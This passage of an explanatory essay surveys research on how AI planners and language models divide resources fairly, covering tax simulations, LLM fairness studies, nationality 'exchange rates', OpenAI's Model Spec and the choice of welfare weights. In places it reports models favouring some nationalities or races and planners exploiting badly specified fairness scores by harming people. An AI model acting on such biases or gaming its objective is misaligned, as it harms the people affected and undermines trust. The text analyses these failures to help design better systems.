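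Kumar and Yeoh's solution is to give older benefits less weight. At each step, the agent multiplies the old totals by a number such as 0.99 before adding the new benefits, so a benefit counts half as much after 69 steps. This keeps the totals within a fixed range, and agents learned to share fairly even in the longest runs. Under maximin, tracking only the gaps between people's totals might also work, because those gaps stay small if the agent shares well.

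Fading makes training easier, but it also changes what people can claim. In another of their examples, Alice uses a service alone for ten steps before Bob joins. An agent with full memory may give Bob everything until he catches up, which Kumar and Yeoh think could be unfair to Alice. That seems right if Bob just arrived late. But if the service had wrongly excluded him, he would have a good claim to catch up. An agent that multiplies the weight of past losses by 0.99 at each step would give a loss from 500 steps earlier less than 1% of its original weight.

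### Taxing simulated workers

People may also change their behaviour in response to a sharing rule. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to set taxes while simulated workers learned how to respond. Each simulation had four or ten workers, who gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses. They earned between 10 and 30 coins per house, depending on their skill. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner chose a rate for each of seven income brackets. The simulation then shared the revenue equally among the workers.

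Workers were rewarded for money and penalised for effort. The researchers introduced labour costs and taxes gradually so that workers would not give up work before they learned to earn. They also exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

One of the planner's objectives was equality times productivity:

total income × (1 − n/(n − 1) × Gini coefficient),

where n is the number of workers. For three people, this works out as twice the lowest income plus the middle one. If the figures for policies P, Q and R were incomes, P would score 60 and Q and R would tie at 90. The highest income has no weight at all, so P would still score 60 if Carl had 1,000 instead of 100. The planner still has a reason to let a rich worker earn more, since it can tax the extra income and share it out. But the objective violates the Pareto principle, and it ignores how hard people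 work for their money.

Another objective averaged the workers' utilities, which included a penalty for effort. Zheng and colleagues call this objective utilitarian, although it gives more weight to workers with lower incomes.

They compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates according to the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy where 100 workers each made a single decision, the planner learned almost the same rates as the formula, which is known to be optimal there. In the trading economy it did better:

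| Improvement over the Saez formula | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |
| Weighted average utility | over 8% | 2% |

The comparison was demanding because the researchers tuned the formula to perform as well as it could in each economy. The formula's weakness was that it treats workers' decisions as independent. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less even though they paid none of that tax. The planner also did well even though workers learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

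Which of the existing tax systems looked better depended on the objective. The Saez formula always beat a version of US federal income tax on weighted utility, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the planner's own results also depend on the objective, and on people not responding in ways the model leaves out. The simulated workers could not hide income, for example. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tested a newer planner in the same economy and again used equality times productivity to judge overall welfare.

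Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for real tax policy, since the workers were few, rational and not modelled on real data. With four workers, the planner set the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on those just below and above, and the researchers could offer no intuitive reason for the schedules it learned. A government would need one, because the people paying the highest rates would be entitled to an explanation.

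## How do today's AI models divide things between people?

Zheng and colleagues gave their tax planner an objective to maximise, but someone who asks a chatbot how to split an inheritance usually just asks for a fair division and leaves the definition of fairness to the model. To find out which divisions models treat as fair, researchers have given them problems that human volunteers had already solved.

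### A lamp, a clock and a rug

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems from a 2007 experiment by Herreiner and Puppe, repeating each problem 100 times per model. The models had to find the fairest way to divide a few indivisible goods, and sometimes money, among people who valued the goods differently. They could leave goods unused.

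They explain the standards of fairness with a smaller example. Two people share three goods, say a lamp, a clock and a rug. The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | Total | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | Lamp | 35, 35 | 70 | Equitability |
| Lamp | Clock | 45, 40 | 85 | Envy-freeness |
| Lamp | Clock and rug | 45, 65 | 110 | Maximin |
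| Lamp and rug | Clock | 80, 40 | 120 | Largest total |

A division is equitable if the gap between the best-off and worst-off person is as small as possible, and envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Envy-freeness doesn't need a common scale of wellbeing, because each person compares the shares only by their own values.

The equal division leaves the clock unused, and both people would be better off under the maximin division, so choosing the equal one is a form of levelling down. In all but one of the test problems, the most equal division left a way to make somebody better off without making anyone worse off.

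In one problem, 32.6% of people chose the only perfectly equal division even though it was wasteful, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. Given the waste, this difference is not clearly a fault in the models. But they didn't consistently avoid waste either, since in two problems all four tended to discard a good to prevent envy.

A problem with money is more telling, because equality costs nothing there. Three people share three goods and 5 units of money:

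| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person takes the good with their own number and the second person also gets the money, everyone ends up with 45. Among the human volunteers, 55.1% found this solution. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did. The largest total, 140, comes from giving the third person two goods, which leaves the first person with at most 5 units.

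### Failing to find it or not wanting it?

The models might have rejected equal divisions or failed to find them. Hosseini and Khanna tested which was true by offering the models a menu of four or five divisions. GPT-4o then chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it, and Gemini usually picked the division with the largest total.

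GPT-4o and Claude, then, differed from people in large part because they searched poorly for ways to divide the goods. The models' explanations support this. They often handed out goods one at a time, giving each to someone who valued it highly, a shortcut that tends to produce a large total but rarely an equal result. Their answers also changed with the order in which the prompt listed the people or goods.

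Poor searching doesn't fully explain the results, because the models tended to maximise total welfare when the prompt gave them other aims and didn't explicitly ask for fairness. Telling a model what to care about didn't help much either. When told to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced the most equal division in only about 17% of its answers, and the other models did worse.

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, found something similar in simulated hospital triage. Eight patients competed for three intensive-care beds, two ventilators and other resources. The researchers chose cases in which utilitarian, prioritarian, maximin and other rules favour different divisions, so that a model's choice could show which rule it followed. They gave one agent texts on an ethical theory and had it negotiate with a second agent over three rounds. Agents did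 not consistently follow the theory they had been given. They ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which are no longer leading models, but the result is a good reason to check a model's allocations against the formula it is supposed to apply.

### Stricter than people

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that includes GPT-5.6-Terra, a much more recent model than GPT-4o. Models had to judge whether their own share of a division was acceptable. In a typical question, the model is one of four pirates dividing ten items. It values all ten at $236 and receives items it values at $73. That is more than a quarter of the total, which would be $59, but another pirate may have a better share.

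The researchers had already asked 150 people the same questions. The table shows how often people and models accepted shares that met one of three standards: a full quarter of the value, a quarter after adding one more item, or the most a pirate could guarantee by sorting the items into four piles and taking the worst pile.

| | Saw only their own share | Saw everyone's share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% |
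| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% |

People and models ranked the standards in broadly the same order, with envy-free shares at the top, but the models were much less willing to accept anything weaker. This can be a problem because an envy-free division may not exist. In the example with the lamp, the clock and the rug, every way of handing out all three goods leaves somebody envious. A model negotiating for someone could therefore turn down a deal that the person would have accepted.

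The models also accepted over 80% of the available swaps that would benefit both sides, while people accepted fewer than half. Some people agreed to swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. Han and colleagues see this as a sign of self-interest, but it may only show that a model playing a pirate works out what is best for that pirate.

The wording of the question mattered too. The researchers examined the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with a quarter of the value or with other people's shares. When asked about swapping, they reasoned mostly about their own payoff, unless the division was already envy-free.

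Han and colleagues didn't ask the models to divide anything, so their results don't show whether newer models would find the equal divisions that GPT-4o missed. But their study suggests that better reasoning alone doesn't bring a model's judgements closer to people's. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matched person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

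The best-known claim about how models weigh people comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) that best fitted the answers:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

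where Φ turns the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. For lives saved in each country, they fitted a curve to the utilities,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their curves give the same utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. It also ranked Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones.

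Even a weak preference between countries can produce an exchange rate of ten to one. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries, every variance is 1, and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. The model would then choose one Japanese life over one American life only 63% of the time. It would choose ten American lives over one American life equally often, because 0.2 × ln(10) is 0.46. The exchange rate is ten to one because nationality affects the model's choices as much as a tenfold difference in the number of lives does. A high rate can therefore mean that nationality has a large effect on the model's choices or that the number of lives has a small effect.

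The question is also ambiguous. When asked which of two states of the world it would prefer, a model could interpret this as asking which is the better news. That is different from deciding whom to save when the others will die.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The model chose that option every time. When the researchers removed it, the model again favoured some countries over others. They conclude that the unequal values are largely a product of the test.

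This is strong evidence against the idea that GPT-4o would knowingly sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. But the forced answers still matter, because a planner with one dose of medicine left can't answer "no preference", and a consistent lean towards one nationality would determine who gets it. The developer could avoid this by having the planner break ties at random.

### Do newer models have stable exchange rates?

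In later tests, recent models also gave consistent answers when the wording stayed the same. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. For choices between countries, the utilities correctly predicted 93% of the answers not used to fit them.

The exchange rates are much less stable when the task changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, but for the median pair, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

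We can't apply these figures directly to GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate, because Trhlik and colleagues measure an exchange rate as a ratio of two utilities, not of lives. But their examples show that a model's rankings can change with the setting. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when tested in the school-essay setting. It did so for none of the regions in the news, Reddit and no-task settings. A developer who tests a model only with questions outside any task may therefore learn little about the values it will express in use.

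The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Its questions about countries cover whose growing influence a model would welcome and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. The answers can't confirm or refute the claim about lives, because a person can distrust a government without thinking its citizens matter less.

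Models can also treat people unequally in more ordinary moral dilemmas. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) counted how often models decided for or against people of different races and religions. DeepSeek-V3.2 decided for Hispanic people at a rate of 9.7% and against them at a rate of 25.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates were 10.4% and 14.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gemma 2 9B showed no bias for or against any group.

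Even a stable answer to a survey question may not predict what a model does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gave models 15 standard tests of preferences, including how much they care about inequality. The models then played three games in which their own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. The tests did not consistently predict how the models played. Behaviour in one game helped to predict behaviour in the others, so the models' choices weren't purely random. A developer who wants to know how a model will allocate hospital beds should probably test it on simulated allocations rather than ask it survey questions about the value of a life.

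### What OpenAI asks of its models

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the thinking behind the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI wants the benefits of AI to reach many people instead of a few, but it treats this as a task for the company. It writes that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

OpenAI says its models should follow a chain of command that puts OpenAI's instructions first, then developers', then users'. OpenAI argues that if a model obeyed only the instructions it considered good for society, the company would be in the position of judging morality for everyone.

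OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains two main kinds of rule. Hard rules, which developers and users can't override, are mostly prohibitions on things like contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. Defaults are the model's best guess at what people want when they haven't said, and people can change them. The October 2025 version also calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to OpenAI's mission. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists "Uphold fairness" among the rules. OpenAI keeps revising the document, and *PowerBench* (2026) cites a version from 18 August 2026.

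Under this approach, whether the planner is utilitarian or prioritarian is mainly up to the developer or user. Hard rules, including discrimination law where it applies, limit what the planner may do, but they don't determine how much extra weight it gives to benefits for people who are badly off.

This keeps one company from imposing a disputed theory of justice on everybody who uses its models. But the people a decision affects are often neither developers nor users. A hospital can instruct its triage system, for example, but its patients can't. The chain of command mainly provides what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, and relies on hard rules and the law for much of the rest. It also can't avoid the question of distribution altogether, because a model asked for a "fair" division has to use some standard of fairness.

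### Does behaviour match the text?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec, teach the wrong lesson or miss unusual situations. In the company's own tests, newer models broadly follow the Spec better than older ones, but the tests include only a few examples for each part of it.

The research on sharing suggests two more specific gaps, the first in following instructions. If a user asks for the most equal division, the chain of command gives the model no reason to produce a different one, but GPT-4o usually did. That result is old, and better reasoning may since have fixed much of the problem.

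In the pirate game, GPT-5.6-Terra turned down most shares of a kind that people usually accepted. If a default is supposed to be a good guess at what people want, the model's default on fairness is a poor one, at least in this game. Someone who uses such a model to negotiate should tell it in advance what they would settle for.

The exchange rates are harder to compare with the text. Giving up ten lives in one country to save one in another would conflict with a commitment to human rights, since those rights don't depend on nationality. But GPT-4o's forced answers don't establish that it would make that trade.

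## What goes wrong when an AI optimises for fairness, and who sets the weights?

Developers who don't want a model to decide what "fair" means can write a formula for it and train a planner to maximise the score. The planner then searches for anything that raises the score, including options the developers didn't anticipate. Several formulas that look sensible reward bad choices, but developers can often discover this with simple arithmetic before training.

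### Penalising the gap

An earlier example showed that subtracting twice the gap between the best-off and worst-off person can make a planner level everyone down. With a penalty of any size λ, the formula is

score = total − λ × (highest level − lowest level).

Policy P, which puts Amir at 10, Beth at 40 and Carl at 100, scores 150 − 90λ, and the disaster that leaves all three at 10 scores 30. The planner therefore ranks the disaster above Policy P whenever λ is above 4/3.

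The trouble starts before that, once λ is above 1. An extra unit for Carl adds 1 to the total and λ to the penalty, so the planner can then raise its score by making him worse off. With λ at 1.2, P scores 42, but cutting Carl from 100 to 40 raises the score to 54. This scoring rule fails the earlier check that one person's gain must always raise the score.

The safe value of λ also depends on how the developer writes the rest of the formula. If the score uses average wellbeing instead of the total, λ has to be below 1 divided by the number of people. A λ of 0.05 is harmless in a pilot with ten users, but with 1,000 users it rewards the planner for harming whoever is best off.

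A concave sum avoids the problem at any setting. With square roots, for example, the sum is 19.49 for P and 9.49 for the disaster. A floor also avoids it, because making Carl worse off never helps anyone reach the floor. If the planner maximises the total on condition that nobody is below 10, P and the disaster both qualify, and the planner chooses P because its total is higher.

### Whose scale?

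The figures for Amir, Beth and Carl are comparable by assumption. A real planner has to get its figures from surveys or people's choices, and each person's figures come in their own units. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare ways of putting such figures on a common scale. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Variance normalisation rescales each person's ratings so that everyone's are equally spread out.

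Suppose a planner has to choose one of four sites for a clinic, and Farah and Gus have each rated the sites from 0 to 10. The last two columns divide each person's ratings by their range or their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), then add the results.

| Site | Farah | Gus | Sum, by range | Sum, by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
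| 3 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Range normalisation picks site 2 and variance normalisation picks site 1. Farah sees little difference between three of the sites, so her ratings are less spread out than Gus's, and variance normalisation gives her more weight by equalising the spread.

If the planner drops site 4, which neither of them wants, variance normalisation picks site 2 instead, by 2.34 to 2.22. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation that respects the Pareto principle is vulnerable to such changes and to lying, unless it lets one party dictate the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would measure the spread over all the options a person might ever face. That would keep the scales fixed when a site drops out, but they admit it is much harder in practice.

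They tentatively favour variance normalisation because they think it comes closest to giving everyone an equal say, but an equal say can be the wrong aim. If Farah needs dialysis three times a week and Gus would save a short walk, both methods hide how much more Farah stands to gain. Normalising makes more sense for matters of taste than for needs, where even rough evidence about what people stand to gain is better than none. A developer can also rerun a choice on another scale, or with unwanted options added or removed. If the winner changes, the ratings alone don't settle the choice.

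### One bad number

Maximin depends on a single estimate, that of the worst-off person, which may be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people are all at 50, and the planner's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest estimate will be around 34, and the planner will help the person it belongs to, who is no worse off than anyone else. By contrast, the average of all 1,000 estimates will usually be off by less than 0.2.

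If one person is at zero under every policy, every Nash welfare product is zero and the planner can't rank the policies. Adding a small constant to everyone's level avoids this, but the size of the constant can decide which policy wins, as it did with the two chatbot answers. Suppose one policy puts three people at 0, 50 and 50, and another puts them at 1, 20 and 20. With 0.01 added to every level, the products are about 25 and 404, so the second policy wins. With 1 added, they are 2,601 and 882, so the first wins.

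To check whether errors in the data affect the decision, the developer can change one person's figure at a time by a plausible error and count how often the decision changes. If it changes often, the developer can replace the lowest level with the average of the worst-off tenth. With 1,000 people, that tenth is 100 people, so an error in one person's figure moves the average by a hundredth of the error.

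### Needs that nothing can meet

Hana has a wellbeing of 5 and an illness that doctors can barely treat. A planner has 100 units of money, and each unit could raise Hana's wellbeing by 0.01 or raise one of 100 other people from 20 to 22. A planner who follows maximin or leximin spends everything on Hana, who ends up at 6, while the others miss out on a total of 200 units of wellbeing. Hana receives everything because she gains too little to catch up with the others, whereas a utility monster receives everything because it gains so much.

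This problem can arise even if every figure is correct. An isoelastic rule gives Hana the first unit of money only if the priority parameter γ is above about 3.7. A developer can find such cases in advance by calculating how much wellbeing the planner will give up elsewhere for each unit it gives the worst-off person. Here the ratio is 200, and under leximin it has no upper limit.

Gabriel suggests that people behind a veil of ignorance might want AI to benefit the least well off as much as possible, which, applied worldwide, would mean helping the worst-off people first. Read literally, that principle has the same problem. A planner that ignored Hana completely would also be hard to defend, so a developer might set aside a fixed share of the budget for people who are expensive to help.

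### The poor in a rich district

Formulas that compare group averages can miss the people who most need help. Suppose half the people in one district score 5 on a measure of wellbeing and half score 55, while everyone in another district scores 25. The averages are 30 and 25, so a planner that helps the district with the lower average would choose the second, although everyone who scores 5 lives in the first. If it compared the worst-off tenth of each district, it would choose the first.

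Finding out which individuals are in need costs money that could have gone to aid. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* compares giving aid to everyone in the neediest areas with selecting people one by one. Say a budget covers 100 aid packages, and a survey to find the people in need would cost as much as 30 of them. In an area where 80% of people are in need, handing out all 100 packages without a survey reaches about 80 people in need, while paying for the survey leaves packages for only 70. If 50% are in need, the survey is worth paying for, because aid then reaches 70 people in need instead of about 50. The paper finds that targeting areas does better when budgets are small, data is expensive, inequality is high and individual welfare is hard to predict.

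However, these results are about total benefit. The paper's model gives the same value to helping anyone whose welfare is below a threshold, no matter how far below. Someone who is destitute in a comfortable area may therefore get nothing from the more efficient method. A planner that targets areas also needs a way for such people to ask for help.

### A term, a floor or a strict order

A developer can protect the worst off in three main ways. A weighted term adds k times the lowest level to the total. A hard floor rules out any option that leaves someone below a threshold t. A strict order puts one aim first and uses the next only to break ties.

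| Form | Choice among P, Q and R | Most the planner gives up for one unit to the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|
| Total + k × lowest level | P if k is below 1, Q from 1 to 9, R above 9 | k units of the total, besides the unit itself |
| Largest total with nobody below t | P if t is up to 10, Q up to 25, R up to 30 | No limit below t, nothing extra above it |
| Highest minimum, then largest total | R | No limit |

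Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, writes that philosophers often want to exclude unacceptable policies first and compare consequences only among the rest, while economists usually weigh everything against everything else. He also notes that philosophers often treat a policy as either just or unjust, without degrees.

That difference is a good guide to when a strict order works. If the first aim is a condition that many options meet, such as not breaking the law, the planner can choose among those options to pursue the second aim. If the first aim is a quantity that the planner can nearly always increase a little, such as the lowest level of wellbeing, options rarely tie on it, so the second aim hardly ever matters.

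A floor suits cases in which falling below some level is especially bad and there are enough resources to keep everyone above it. When resources fall short, the planner needs a fallback. No policy keeps all three people above 30, so none meets a floor of 35. If the fallback is to bring the lowest person as close to the floor as possible, the planner will spend everything on Hana. Floors can also fail because of how agents are trained. Gabriel reports that methods for training an agent under constraints require developers to specify every constraint in advance, and that agents tend to satisfy them only approximately. A floor that must never be breached therefore needs a separate check that blocks any action that would breach it.

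For most other choices, a weighted term or a concave sum is the better default, because small errors in the figures change the score only slightly and no one person's need can take up the whole budget. The drawback is that under a weighted term, the planner will accept any loss to Amir if Carl's gain is large enough. A developer who finds some losses unacceptable can add a floor that rules them out.

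### How leaky a bucket?

A weighted formula needs a value for γ. To think about this choice, the economist Arthur Okun suggested imagining that you are carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket, and asking how much you would let leak out before you stopped. When γ is 1, raising someone from 10 to 11 counts as much as raising someone else from 100 to 110. A planner would therefore take 10 units from a person with 110 as long as more than 1 reached a person with 10. If one person has K times as much as another, the largest fraction of a small transfer that can acceptably be lost is 1 − K^(−γ).

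| γ | Giver has twice as much | Giver has ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 1.25 | 58% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 97% |
| 2 | 75% | 99% |

Many people would accept losing half of a transfer when the giver has twice as much as the recipient, but might hesitate at losing 99% when the giver has ten times as much. Both answers matter because a single value of γ sets the acceptable loss for every ratio in the row.

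HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a 2026 review for the UK finance ministry, collects estimates of the equivalent number for income or consumption:

| Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Current UK income tax | 1.5 |
| Saving and interest rates | 1.6 |
| Demand for insurance | 2.2 |
| Life satisfaction at different incomes | 1.3 |
| UK estimates, pooled | 1.5 |
| Earlier survey of experts | Mean 1.35, median 1 |
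| The review's own survey | Median 1, or 1.4 among its expert group |

The tax estimate assumes that governments set taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing. For someone who pays 30% of their income in tax and 40% on the next pound, the estimate is ln(1 − 0.4)/ln(1 − 0.3), or 1.43. Governments also set taxes to raise revenue, preserve incentives and win elections, so this is only a loose measure of what a society thinks is fair. The insurance estimate is an even looser one, because it measures how people treat risks to themselves. According to the review, estimates from foreign aid can be below 1.

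### Weights in government

Some governments already use such numbers. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK guide to appraising public spending, gives each income group a weight of

(national median income / group's median income)^1.3.

A pound to a group with half the national median income therefore counts as 2.46 pounds. Officials who use these weights must also show the unweighted figures. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 instead when comparing people today with richer people in the future, although it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The review recommends 1.25 for both purposes. It says the two numbers measure different things, but defends a single value as a convention that simplifies appraisals.

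*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes how a November 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the US federal guide to assessing regulations, let agencies weight benefits by income. The government withdrew the revision in February 2025, as *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) recounts. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends weights as a way to make each recorded dollar represent the same amount of welfare, whoever receives it. It was written by someone who worked on the first analysis in the Federal Register to use such weights.

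Blomquist, in *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis*, would base the main estimates on market values and let decision-makers weigh the effects on different groups themselves. These unweighted estimates still contain a contested moral judgement, though they appear not to, because they favour people with more money, who can pay more for the same benefit. Manski discusses an analysis of policing in which the standard method would move officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. The researchers disliked this result but still defended the method, partly by appeal to Kaldor and Hicks's compensation test.

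### Income is not wellbeing

Nearly all these estimates concern money, so a developer can't copy them directly into a formula for wellbeing. The review separates the diminishing value of money from any extra priority for people whose wellbeing is low, and its framework sets that priority at zero.

How people share money doesn't always show whether they are utilitarians or prioritarians. Suppose wellbeing is the logarithm of income, and a utilitarian adds it up. Now suppose instead that wellbeing is the square root of income, and a prioritarian with γ at 1 adds up the logarithms of wellbeing. The logarithm of the square root of income is half the logarithm of income, so both rank every distribution of income the same way. A survey about sharing money would give both a score of 1, although the utilitarian gives no priority to people with low wellbeing and the prioritarian gives them quite a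 lot.

If a planner's figures already measure wellbeing, applying 1.25 to them would count the diminishing value of money a second time. Under policy P, a small benefit to Amir would then count 18 times as much as the same benefit to Carl. That weighting may be morally right, but the tax and insurance data are no reason to adopt it.

### Hedging between moral theories

One response to disagreement about weights is to treat it as uncertainty. A decision-maker assigns each moral theory a probability, multiplies it by the theory's score for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the only candidates are the utilitarian rule and maximin, and we put each theory's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Policies P, Q and R score 1, 0.75 and 0 under the utilitarian rule, and 0, 0.75 and 1 under maximin. Q wins as long as the utilitarian rule has a probability between 25% and 75%.

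This result depends on the scale, just as comparisons between people do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of total and average utilitarianism, which disagree about population size. If we assume the two theories attach equal importance to choices about a world with one person, the total theory dominates nearly every real decision, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If we assume equal importance in a world with an enormous population, the average theory dominates instead. Variance normalisation is meant to prevent this, but Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that it can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person takes seriously. Following the theory one finds most plausible has the same flaw.

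Another approach treats the theories as parties to a negotiation. If they choose the policy with the largest Nash product, using each side's worst policy as the baseline, Q wins with a product of 0.5625 against zero. But if policy P is already in force and remains so without a deal, utilitarians have nothing to gain from a deal and will refuse one. The starting point protects them, as it protected Carl when he bargained from 60.

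Neither method determines whose theories a developer should include. Gabriel objects that someone who has carefully weighed every theory would still have to persuade people who assign the theories different probabilities. Hedging protects a developer against their own mistakes, but it doesn't give them the authority to decide for everyone else.

### Principles that people can share

Gabriel thinks developers should look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. Even if someone found the true theory, they probably couldn't convince everyone with evidence and argument, and building it into a powerful technology could amount to domination. He suggests looking for an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principle for different reasons. For example, a religious person may support human rights because life is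 sacred, and someone else may support them because they tend to promote welfare.

Such a consensus may support a guaranteed minimum more readily than a particular value of γ. Gabriel reports broad agreement on protection from violence, and perhaps on access to food, shelter, health care and education, though claims to these goods have less support in practice. People from many traditions might agree that nobody should go hungry and still disagree about how much more a benefit matters to someone at 40 than to someone at 70, so it is hard to imagine them agreeing on a γ of 1.25.

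Gabriel suggests handling the remaining disagreement through discussion and voting, especially on an AI system's most basic rules. A vote gives people equal influence and can make the result legitimate even for those who lose. But it raises questions it can't easily answer, such as whether individuals or states should be represented, and the paradoxes of social choice return when people have to pick a voting rule. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) points out that large institutions already use organised public deliberation, but its use for AI was then at a very early stage.

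*Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) treats giving everyone a say in what a very powerful AI pursues as a way to hedge against moral error. Every moral theory would have a seat in a real-life parliament, so a mistaken theory would be less likely to control everything. Including everyone is itself a moral commitment, and someone confident in their own values may expect a worse result from it. But people who can't agree on the right theory still have a reason to prefer some influence to the risk of having none.

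Manski would include public opinion in the welfare function. He worries that economists choose welfare functions far removed from what people value, and sometimes pick ones that justify policies they already favour. He would let a person's utility include their views about equity, so a utilitarian planner would respond to a public that dislikes inequality. He accepts that some people want more inequality or favour discrimination, and their wishes would count too. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a minority's claims shouldn't depend on how the majority feels about them.

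### Does a fixed weight impose one view?

Someone who rejects a planner's value of γ can fairly complain that its developer has imposed a moral view on them. The complaint applies to every value, including zero. A developer who leaves the weights out of the code, so that the planner maximises the total, still imposes the utilitarian view on people who want priority for the worst off.

A developer can still open its choice of weight to public scrutiny. The review warns officials against choosing ethical parameters as "philosopher-kings" and hiding them in a technical formula, and recommends that they publish their reasons and the effects of the alternatives. The Green Book's practice of showing weighted and unweighted results together also works for an AI planner that advises a person. It works less well for one that makes thousands of decisions a day, because somebody has to fix the weight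 in advance. For a public service, a body accountable to voters should set the weight, with a date for reviewing it. Review matters because, as Gabriel notes, past societies accepted serious injustices and we may be making similar mistakes.

The developer can also report how much the choice of weight affects the decision. The Green Book calls for switching values, the points at which a change in an assumption would change the decision. For policies P, Q and R under the isoelastic rule, these are about 0.43 and 6.6, as found earlier. Since 1, 1.25 and 2 all lie between them, people who favour any of these weights can accept Q without settling their disagreement. A utilitarian will still object, but can at least see from the published switching values that the decision went against them because of the weight.
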